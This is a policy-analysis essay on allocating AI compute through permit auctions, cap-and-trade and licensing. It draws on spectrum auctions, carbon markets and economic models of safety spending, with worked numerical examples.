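Windfall Trust reports that Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that permit revenue could pay for so much welfare spending, and that the economy would grow by 50% in 2032. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accuses him of misrepresenting the proposal. His doubt about revenue is reasonable, since permits would sell for much less if AI took over jobs more slowly. But then more people would still have wages and fewer would depend on the dividend. The plan would fare worse if AI replaced many workers without making companies want many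 more machines.

The United States and China would also have to divide the total between them before either held an auction. Dividing it by population would favour China, while dividing it by existing AI chips would favour the United States.

### Bornstein and Bedi's free allowances

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a cap-and-trade scheme to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies compete. It covers only inference, because they fear that a cap on all computation would damage research. The government would give companies annual allowances, measured in units of power, instead of auctioning them. Companies could trade their allowances or save them for later years.

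They reject an auction because they expect companies to move abroad to avoid paying, which they call "AI leakage". The term comes from carbon leakage, the movement of polluting companies to countries with weaker rules. Carbon schemes in the European Union, China, California and South Korea give away at least some of their allowances for this reason.

A government can base free allowances on each company's past emissions, which is called grandfathering. This rewards companies that polluted heavily before the scheme began. Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking, which gives each company

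allowances = output × benchmark × adjustment.

Output is the number of operations the company performs, perhaps averaged over two years. The benchmark is the power a reasonably efficient company needs per operation. The adjustment is normally 1, but the government could raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that has broken the rules.

Suppose a company performs 1,000 units of inference and the benchmark is one unit of power for each. It receives 1,000 allowances. If it needs only 0.8 units of power per unit of inference, it uses 800 allowances and can sell 200. If it needs 1.25, its allowances cover only 800 units of inference, and it has to buy 250 more to serve all its customers.

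Bornstein and Bedi also prove that such a market reduces computation, under simplified assumptions. A company in their model chooses how many operations, *x*, to perform. More operations reduce its model's errors, which cost it *x*^(−*k*), where *k* is a positive number that describes how quickly the errors fall. Each operation costs *a* in electricity and other expenses. Without the scheme, the company does best by choosing

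*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

If the allowance for one operation sells for *b*, the best choice becomes

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

For example, with *k* = 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, computation falls from 1 to 0.5. Even a company with plenty of free allowances cuts back, because every operation uses up an allowance it could have sold.

The proof takes the price *b* as given and requires it to be above zero. If the government issued more allowances than companies needed, the price could fall to zero and the second formula would become the same as the first. The proof also treats each company's free allocation as fixed. Under benchmarking, however, a company that performs more operations this year gets more allowances later, which gives it less reason to cut back. The scheme would probably make inference more energy-efficient, but it is less certain to limit total computation.

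### Machine time and bundles

A developer would need a compute permit in addition to the machines it buys or rents. If the machines for one unit of compute cost $3 million and the permit costs $6 million, the developer pays $9 million in total.

Gupta reports in *AI compute has a governance problem* that three regulated exchanges, including CME Group, have already announced financial products based on compute prices. A developer could use a futures contract to protect itself against a rise in compute rental prices, but the contract would not give it legal permission to train a model.

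Auctionomics, the company of Nobel prize-winning auction designer Paul Milgrom, and OneChronos, which builds electronic exchanges, are planning an auction for chip time. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes the usual alternative, in which an AI company phones a provider and asks for a price. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* reports that buyers can end up with chips that lack the storage or network connections they need, or lose a deal when someone else offers more.

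Compute is hard to sell in separate pieces because the value of one piece often depends on the others. Suppose a data centre auctions a cluster in two one-week lots. A drug company needs both weeks for a run worth $10 million, and one week alone is worthless to it. A bank would pay $6 million for the first week, and a film studio would pay $5 million for the second. In two separate auctions, the drug company might win the first week for just over $6 million before it learned what the studio would pay. It would then have to pay over $11 million in total for a $10 million run, or give up the second week and lose what it had already spent.

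A combinatorial auction avoids this problem by letting companies bid on bundles. The drug company offers $10 million for both weeks together, but the bank and the studio win because their bids total $11 million. If the studio had offered only $3 million, the drug company would have won both weeks. The drug company doesn't pay for a week it can't use in either case.

Bidders can also name substitutes. In one of Salmon's examples, a company would prefer Nvidia's B200 chips but would accept more of the older H100s for more hours at a slightly lower price. Bidding is difficult because ten lots can form 1,023 possible bundles, and thirty lots can form more than a billion. The planned market would use AI agents to turn a bidder's plain-English description of its needs into a detailed bid.

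Auctionomics and OneChronos have a commercial interest in such a market, and much of Salmon's case for it comes from their co-founders. His claim that the industry could hardly raise trillions of dollars without such a market deserves some scepticism, because companies are already spending record sums on data centres. The case for bundles is stronger because it depends on how people use compute.

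A permit auction would need bundles less, because permits are interchangeable and a developer can use them on any suitable machine. But it might still need all-or-nothing bids. In the risk-weighted example, A wanted 40 units and got 5. If A needs all 40 to train its model, the 5 are useless unless it can buy more permits from B or C. With all-or-nothing bids, A would have dropped out and the government would have had 10 permits left to sell later.

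### Splitting runs to avoid the threshold

Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work to stay below the permit threshold. If the scheme covered runs above 10^25 operations, for example, a developer could train a model in four stages of 4 × 10^24 and call each a separate run. The regulator could add up all the computation that went into the final model, including any earlier model it was built on. This would catch most simple cases, though a developer might still train ten specialised models that work as one system. The regulator could instead count a developer's total training compute, but then a company with hundreds of small, harmless models would also need permits.

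Plan A's permits cover the chips, so a developer could not avoid them by splitting a training run. It could only try to use hardware outside the scheme, which exempts consumer devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* considers whether someone could quietly gather the equivalent of 5–10% of all the consumer hardware of 2026, which could become possible if production grew enough. Under Plan A, once production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to cap consumer chips too, or require a design that doesn't work for AI training.

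A cap on one kind of computing can also push developers towards another. Under Christoph's scheme, they could use less compute for training and more for inference, which increasingly improves a model's results. Under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, they could use more compute for training to produce a model that needs less power to run.

### Setting the cap

The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, is the main example of the danger of setting a cap too high. Regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%, according to Christoph, who concludes that a flawed market can recover. The market caused only part of that fall, because other policies and cheaper renewable energy also reduced emissions.

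Issuing too many permits could do more harm in AI than in carbon markets. A year of surplus carbon permits adds a little to a large stock of greenhouse gas, and a stricter cap can partly make up for it later. But a single surplus training run could produce a dangerous model, and if someone steals or publishes the weights, no later cap can undo it. Letting companies save permits adds to the risk, because a developer could buy them cheaply in a year with a loose cap and use them all for one enormous run. The regulator could prevent this by making permits expire.

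In the three-developer example, a cap of 140 would exceed the 130 units that the developers want, so they could offer next to nothing for each permit. A regulator that gives permits away may set the cap too high because it has to ask companies how much compute they need, and they have good reason to exaggerate. An auction discourages exaggeration because companies pay for what they request. The regulator could also sell the permits in several rounds with a minimum price and hold back any that nobody buys.

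If the cap is too low, the price may rise so much that valuable projects stop. To prevent this, a government could promise to sell extra permits whenever the price passes a certain level. This would be reasonable if the cap mainly served to raise money or save energy, but it would make little sense if the cap marked the most training the government considered safe, because high demand would then allow training beyond that amount.

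### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed halved each year, a cap of 100 units would allow as much capability next year as 200 units do now. The regulator would have to lower the cap to 50 units next year and 25 the year after to keep the allowed capability constant. Nobody can predict the rate exactly, so a fixed schedule of cuts would probably be wrong, while sudden cuts would hurt companies that had already bought permits. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it, and a cap would need one even more. The regulator could tell bidders in advance that it may reduce the number of operations each permit covers, so that they could factor the risk into their bids.

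The cap may speed up these improvements, since expensive compute gives developers more reason to economise. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed cheaper ways to train and run its models while American export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Bornstein and Bedi welcome such improvements because their goal is efficiency. But if a regulator wants the cap to slow down dangerous capabilities, these improvements would weaken it.

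Plan A tries to address this by limiting algorithmic progress as well as compute, and by making AI research public so that companies gain less from racing ahead. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought worries that this would create "dry tinder", because compute would keep growing while governments held back the algorithms. If the agreement collapsed, developers could quickly improve the algorithms and run them on far more chips than exist today. A slower-growing cap on compute would reduce this danger, but also the economic growth that is supposed to keep the public and both governments committed to the plan.

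A secret project might also discover a method that needs very little compute. One reply in the online discussion *introduction for and reactions to plan a* argues that such sudden breakthroughs have been rare, and that there is no obvious reason to expect more people to look for them under Plan A. But the price of permits might give companies a reason. If a company had to pay a lot for the right to build more chips, a method that worked on the chips it already had would be worth far more to it than it is today.

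## When would an auction do better or worse than a licensing decision?

Auctions and licensing decisions are not exact rivals. Both choose who gets compute, and a government can attach narrow or flexible terms to either.

Bids can help a government choose the terms of a permit. On the spectrum panel that the Technology Policy Institute summarised, the economist Michael Ostrovsky proposed "dual-track" auctions, in which the regulator would auction the same frequencies in parallel under different rules, such as exclusive and shared use, and compare the bids after allowing for the cost of moving existing users. A government could do the same with 100 compute permits. If bidders offered $600 million for permits with open use and $200 million for permits limited to medicine, the restriction would cost them roughly $400 million. The government could then ask whether the restriction prevents at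 least that much harm.

### What an auction does well

A well-designed auction shows what compute is worth to each company. Having to pay discourages companies from exaggerating that value, and the rules can also remove the incentive to bid low. Under one common design, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A company that values a permit at $100 million then does best by bidding that amount. A lower bid would not reduce the price, which depends on rivals' bids, and the company might lose the permit.

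Companies also waste less money on persuasion in an auction. When the FCC awarded licences through hearings, applicants paid lawyers and engineers to prepare applications, litigate and lobby. A paper from the FCC calls this spending "largely socially unproductive". If five companies each spend $10 million this way to win one licence, the public gets nothing for the $50 million. In an auction, a winning bid of $50 million goes to the government, which can spend it on something useful.

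The FCC (1997) told Congress that auctions took 233 days from application to award, compared with 412 for lotteries and 720 for hearings, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The FCC was judging its own programme, but GAO, Congress's auditing agency, also found auctions quicker and cheaper than the older methods. GAO counted 59 auctions since 1993, which had raised more than $14.5 billion.

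GAO found little or no sign that spectrum auctions had raised consumer prices or slowed the building of networks, as critics had warned they would, but that finding may not hold for compute permits. A mobile company bids for a licence that lasts for years, and carrying an extra phone call doesn't add to what it pays for the licence. A developer uses up a compute permit by computing, so the permit raises the cost of every extra operation, and the developer will probably pass some of that cost on to customers.

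Companies would still lobby under an auction, but over different things. The spectrum panel thought companies might lobby over the estimated cost of moving existing users. With compute permits, they would lobby over the cap, the risk weights and the rules on who may bid. But a government has to announce all three before bidding opens. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department withdrew and restored Anthropic's models without publishing a standard.

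### When the highest bidder is the wrong one

A company's bid reflects what compute is worth to the company, which can be very different from what it is worth to society. Suppose X and Y want the same permit. It is worth $100 million to X and $70 million to Y, but X's project would cause $60 million of harm to outsiders and Y's would cause none. X wins the auction, although its project is worth only $40 million to society and Y's is worth $70 million. *Audited Auctions* (2026), which deals with advertising, points out that this kind of loss has no upper limit. X would still bid $100 million if its project did $600 million of harm.

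The government could charge X for the harm. X would subtract the charge from its bid, so with a charge of $60 million it would bid at most $40 million and Y would win. Y would win with any charge above $30 million, so a regulator that knows only that the harm is between $40 million and $90 million could charge $40 million and the right bidder would still win.

The regulator does need to know whether the harm is above or below $30 million. If X's project did only $20 million of harm, it would be worth $80 million to society, and a $40 million charge would wrongly give the permit to Y. The regulator can't know the dividing line in advance either, because it depends on what the permit is worth to each company. It does best to charge its honest estimate of the harm, which gives the permit to the right company whenever the estimate and the true harm are on the same side of the line.

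Charges fail once the harm exceeds what any company could pay. Suppose company X has assets of $50 billion and its project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 billion. If the government collects only after a disaster, X can lose at most its $50 billion, an expected loss of $500 million. X would therefore go ahead if the project earned it $1 billion.

The government could instead charge companies in advance for the expected harm. If a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage and had a 1% chance of happening, the charge would be $100 billion. No company would pay that, so the charge would work as a ban. At a one-in-a-million chance, it would be only $10 million. Nobody can measure such probabilities well, so the charge would be trivial or prohibitive depending on whose guess the regulator adopted.

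In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose a market-like way to decide how much compute an AI agent gets, but they too consider a market inappropriate for catastrophic or irreversible harm. Under their scheme, outside evaluations cap the agent's compute, and no amount of money or support can raise the cap.

### Sales that harm the losing bidders

A sale can also hurt the bidders who lose. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) starts with the example of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that another country would get them. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million for dismantling weapons and $200 million more from President Clinton. Russia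 also apparently cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debts.

A seller can profit from not selling. Suppose three rival states would each gain 5 from owning a weapon, and whichever one gets it causes a loss of 4 to each of the others. In an ordinary auction, each would bid up to 9: 5 for the weapon and 4 to keep it from a rival. The seller would collect 9, while the winner would gain 5 from the weapon and the other two states would lose 8 in total.

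The seller earns more by keeping the weapon and charging each state 4 not to sell it, or 12 in total. If a state refuses to pay, the seller threatens to sell to one of its rivals, which would leave that state 4 worse off. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller wants as much money as possible and always carries out its threats. A government should not extort money from AI companies, but it could reasonably copy the decision not to sell. The example also shows that a company might bid high for compute because it fears a rival, as well as because it has a valuable project.

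In a more realistic version, each buyer privately knows both what the item is worth to it and how much harm it would do to the others. The seller can design the auction so that buyers reveal the value, but not the harm. A buyer's profit doesn't depend on the harm it causes, so if reporting less harm improved its chances of winning, every buyer would report less. Jehiel and colleagues prove that if the seller wants honest reports, a buyer's chance of winning can't depend on the harm it reports.

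The seller has to treat every buyer as if they would do average harm. In an example with two buyers, each buyer's value and the harm the buyer would cause are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The threat of harm raises the seller's best minimum price from 0.5 to 0.75, so the chance of a sale falls from 75% to 44%. But a careful buyer and a reckless one with the same value face the same conditions. To tell them apart, a government needs evidence other than the bids, for instance from inspecting the developers or testing their models.

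### Buying permits to shut out rivals

Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, apply similar reasoning to the sale of an input to competing firms. Compute permits are such an input. Suppose an established developer would earn $100 million without a competitor and $40 million with one, while a new company would earn $30 million if it got the last permit. The established developer would pay up to $60 million to keep that permit from the new company, even if it had no use for the compute. It would win the auction, and its customers would pay higher prices.

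A limit on how many permits one company may hold reduces this problem. The government could also take back unused permits. But if the cap exists for safety, an unused permit is harmless apart from its effect on competition, and taking it back would encourage developers to run training they don't need.

Licensing decisions have the same weakness. The established developer could spend its $60 million on lawyers and lobbyists to persuade officials that the newcomer is unfit, much as telephone companies used regulatory hearings to delay their rivals. If the developer spent that money in an auction instead, the public would receive it.

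### Universities and safety researchers

A safety laboratory might lose the auction for a permit that sells for $6 million, even if it would use the permit for research worth $50 million to the public. It may not have $6 million. A government loan would solve that problem, but the laboratory still could not earn the money back, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

Some auction theory deliberately takes bidders' wealth into account. *Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities on Budgets* (2025) evaluates auctions by "liquid welfare", which favours bidders who value the item highly and can afford it. It presents an auction that encourages honest bids and always achieves at least a third of the best possible liquid welfare. This is a sensible aim for a seller, but it gives almost no weight to a university with no money.

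Chandra and colleagues instead give more weight to the number of people on each side. Under their scheme, supporters and opponents of an AI agent contribute units of a special currency. The scheme adds up the square roots of each side's contributions and squares each total. Five supporters who give 4 units each score 100, and one opponent who gives 36 units scores 36, so the supporters win although they gave only 20 units in total. The scheme has to verify that every contributor is a different person, because an opponent who posed as nine people giving 4 units each would score 324 with the same 36 units.

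A simpler option is a set-aside, in which the government reserves some permits for universities, safety researchers or small companies and auctions the rest. In the earlier auction with developers A, B and C, reserving 10 of the 100 permits would have shut out C, which valued its 10 units at $60 million. The set-aside would be worthwhile if the reserved compute produced research worth more than that to society, which officials would have to judge themselves.

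Radio auctions also gave special treatment to "designated entities", which include small businesses. These entities made up 484 of the 608 winners that the FCC reported in 1997. That count doesn't measure the value of their licences, and GAO later found the evidence on small businesses less clear than that on prices and competition. A large company could set up a small one to bid on its behalf, so officials would have to check who controls each bidder.

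### Setting a price or a quantity

A government can set the price of compute with a tax and let developers decide how much to use, or cap the quantity and let an auction set the price. The economist Martin Weitzman compared price and quantity controls in 1974, assuming that the regulator must act before it knows exactly how much companies value what it regulates.

Suppose the regulator expects the first unit of compute to be worth about 10 to developers and each further unit to be worth 1 less. The estimate of 10 turns out to be too high or too low by 2. Suppose also that each unit does more harm than the one before it.

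If the harm from an extra unit rises slowly, by 0.25 for each unit in use, the regulator's best cap is 8 units and its best tax is 2 per unit. Its mistake then causes a loss to society of 1.6 under the cap but only 0.1 under the tax. If the harm rises steeply, by 4 for each unit in use, the best cap is 2 units and the best tax is 8 per unit. The loss is then 0.4 under the cap and 6.4 under the tax, because developers who value compute more than expected respond to the tax by using 4 units instead of 2, and the extra units do a lot of harm.

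A cap is therefore safer if danger rises sharply beyond some amount of training compute, as many supporters of compute thresholds seem to believe. For a milder problem such as electricity use, a tax would probably do better. Nobody has measured how steeply the danger from AI rises with training compute.

### Does expensive compute make developers safer?

A permit auction raises the cost of compute for everyone who has to buy permits. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how such a price increase affects safety. Their developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance improves a developer's chance of winning a race, while safety makes a disaster that would hurt all of them less likely. A developer that uses *m* units of compute for performance and *n* for safety achieves

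performance = *B* × *m*^β

safety = *A* × *n*^α × performance^(−θ).

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how much extra compute helps, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

When all developers are alike, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1, and a higher price leads a developer to halve its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41%, because it builds a weaker system that is much easier to secure. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16%, because the loss of safety work outweighs the benefit of a weaker system.

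The model also raises doubts about discounts for careful developers. A very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster extremely unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. But a subsidy for a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often increases the danger, partly because the rival may take less care over safety to keep up. Risk weights and set-asides could cause the same problem, because they also make compute cheaper for some developers than for others.

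Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove them. Developers in the model can't leave the race, whereas losing an auction could force some out. The model also counts safety but not consumer prices, so it can favour letting one developer dominate, which a competition regulator would want to prevent.

### Who inside a laboratory should give up compute?

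An auction divides compute among developers, but each developer still has to divide its own share. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI systems advance from automating programming to outperforming top experts. In this model, the chance of a catastrophe is 75% if nothing changes. Gan takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and does not present it as an estimate.

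A regulator wants more safety research and can take the compute from customers or from capability research. Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5% of what they would have received in those 18 months. Taking compute from customers would not delay the lab's model, but taking it from capability research would. That delay gives safety research more time to produce results, but customers wait longer for the model and for the capability-research compute that is freed when the model is finished.

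Whether the extra safety compute should come from customers alone or also from capability research depends on how much of that freed compute customers can use. If they can use all of it, their share rises to 95%, delay sacrifices a lot of value, and customers should provide the extra safety compute. If they can use no more than their original 45%, capability research should contribute too. The break-even share is 63.5%.

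If a lab puts a constant share of about 15% of its compute into safety, with the extra compute coming from customers, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Putting more than a third into safety at the start and less later cuts the chance to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects the lab for longer. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

These answers depend heavily on how the lab already divides its compute. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it is the cheaper source however much customers can use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes free users and internal use. For OpenAI, he cites an estimate that research took about half in 2025.

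The model has no prices and no rival labs, so it can't predict the result of an auction. It does identify a decision that an auction would leave to each lab, namely how much of its permits to use for safety research. A lab that had paid for its permits would still earn more from customers than from safety research that mostly benefits other people. A government could respond by requiring labs to use a minimum share of every permit for safety research.

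Gan's results suggest that such a rule might not need frequent changes. He tested 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety work did not also improve capabilities, a fixed rule chosen in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the best fixed rule a fully informed regulator could have picked. When safety work did improve capabilities, the gap reached 5.9 points in one of his main cases. The bigger practical problem is that inspectors have trouble telling safety research from capability research, so a lab could meet its minimum by relabelling projects.

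### Four arrangements compared

A government can combine vetting with an auction. Only developers that meet a published safety and security standard may bid, some permits go to universities and small companies, and the terms bar a few dangerous uses. The table compares this vetted auction with three other arrangements. Under the flexible licence, officials approve each developer that meets their standard and bar a few uses. The open auction admits anyone and allows every lawful use.

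| | Case-by-case narrow licence | Flexible licence with exclusions | Open auction | Auction among vetted bidders with set-asides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Information needed** | Value and danger of every use | Fitness of developers, uses to bar | Total amount to sell | Total amount, fitness of bidders, uses to bar, size of set-asides |
| **Speed** | Slow for every new use | Slow at entry, then fast | Fast | Slower at first, then fast |
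| **Room for favouritism** | Large | Moderate | Small | Moderate |
| **Effect on entrants** | Bad | Fairly good | Bad for those with little money | Fairly good |
| **Handling of catastrophic harm** | Good if the use reveals the danger | Good in the barred domains | Very poor | Good if the vetting works |
| **Revenue** | Little | Little, unless the state charges for licences | Usually the most | Usually somewhat less |

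The government needs the least information under an open auction because bids show what compute is worth to each company. It still has to choose the cap, and it learns nothing about danger from the bids. Vetting developers provides some of that evidence. Officials then have to judge whether a developer is safe enough, but not whether its project is more valuable than someone else's. Under case-by-case licensing, they have to judge both, and do so again whenever a company proposes a new use.

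That repetition also makes narrow licences slow, whereas a developer with a flexible licence applies only once. An auction can be quick, but it runs on a schedule, so a company that needs permits in March may have to buy them from another holder if the next sale is in September. Officials can vet bidders before the sale and reuse the results in later sales, unless a bidder or its models change a great deal.

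Officials who decide case by case have the most opportunity to help their friends, because they choose both the companies and the purposes. A flexible licence leaves them one main decision for each developer, and a published standard makes an unfair refusal easier to challenge. In an open auction they can still tilt the rules towards a favoured bidder, but they can't pick the winner directly. Vetting and set-asides bring back some discretion. A government that wanted to exclude a critic could fail it in the security vetting, so a rejected bidder needs a way to appeal before the auction.

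Case-by-case licensing is hard on entrants because they need lawyers for each application and established rivals can object every time. A flexible licence requires only one application. In an open auction, entrants avoid the paperwork, but they may lack cash or face a rival that bids to keep them out. Set-asides help with both problems if the vetting isn't so expensive that only large companies can afford it.

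An open auction is the wrong method where a project could cause a catastrophe. Bids don't reflect the harm, and no charge can make a company pay for damage far beyond its assets. A narrow licence lets officials refuse a plainly dangerous use, though it does little about dangers in the model itself. A flexible licence protects well only if officials have barred the right domains. Vetting can stop a reckless developer from getting any compute, but training can still produce an unexpectedly dangerous model, so the government would also need the power to suspend a permit.

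Both kinds of licence raise little money beyond fees, although the government could charge more for wider rights. An open auction normally raises the most because it has the most bidders. Vetting can reduce revenue sharply if few developers pass. In the example with X and Y, X would have won the open auction and paid about $70 million. If X fails the vetting, Y has no competition and pays only the minimum price, say $40 million. The government then collects about $30 million less, but the permit goes to the project worth more to society.
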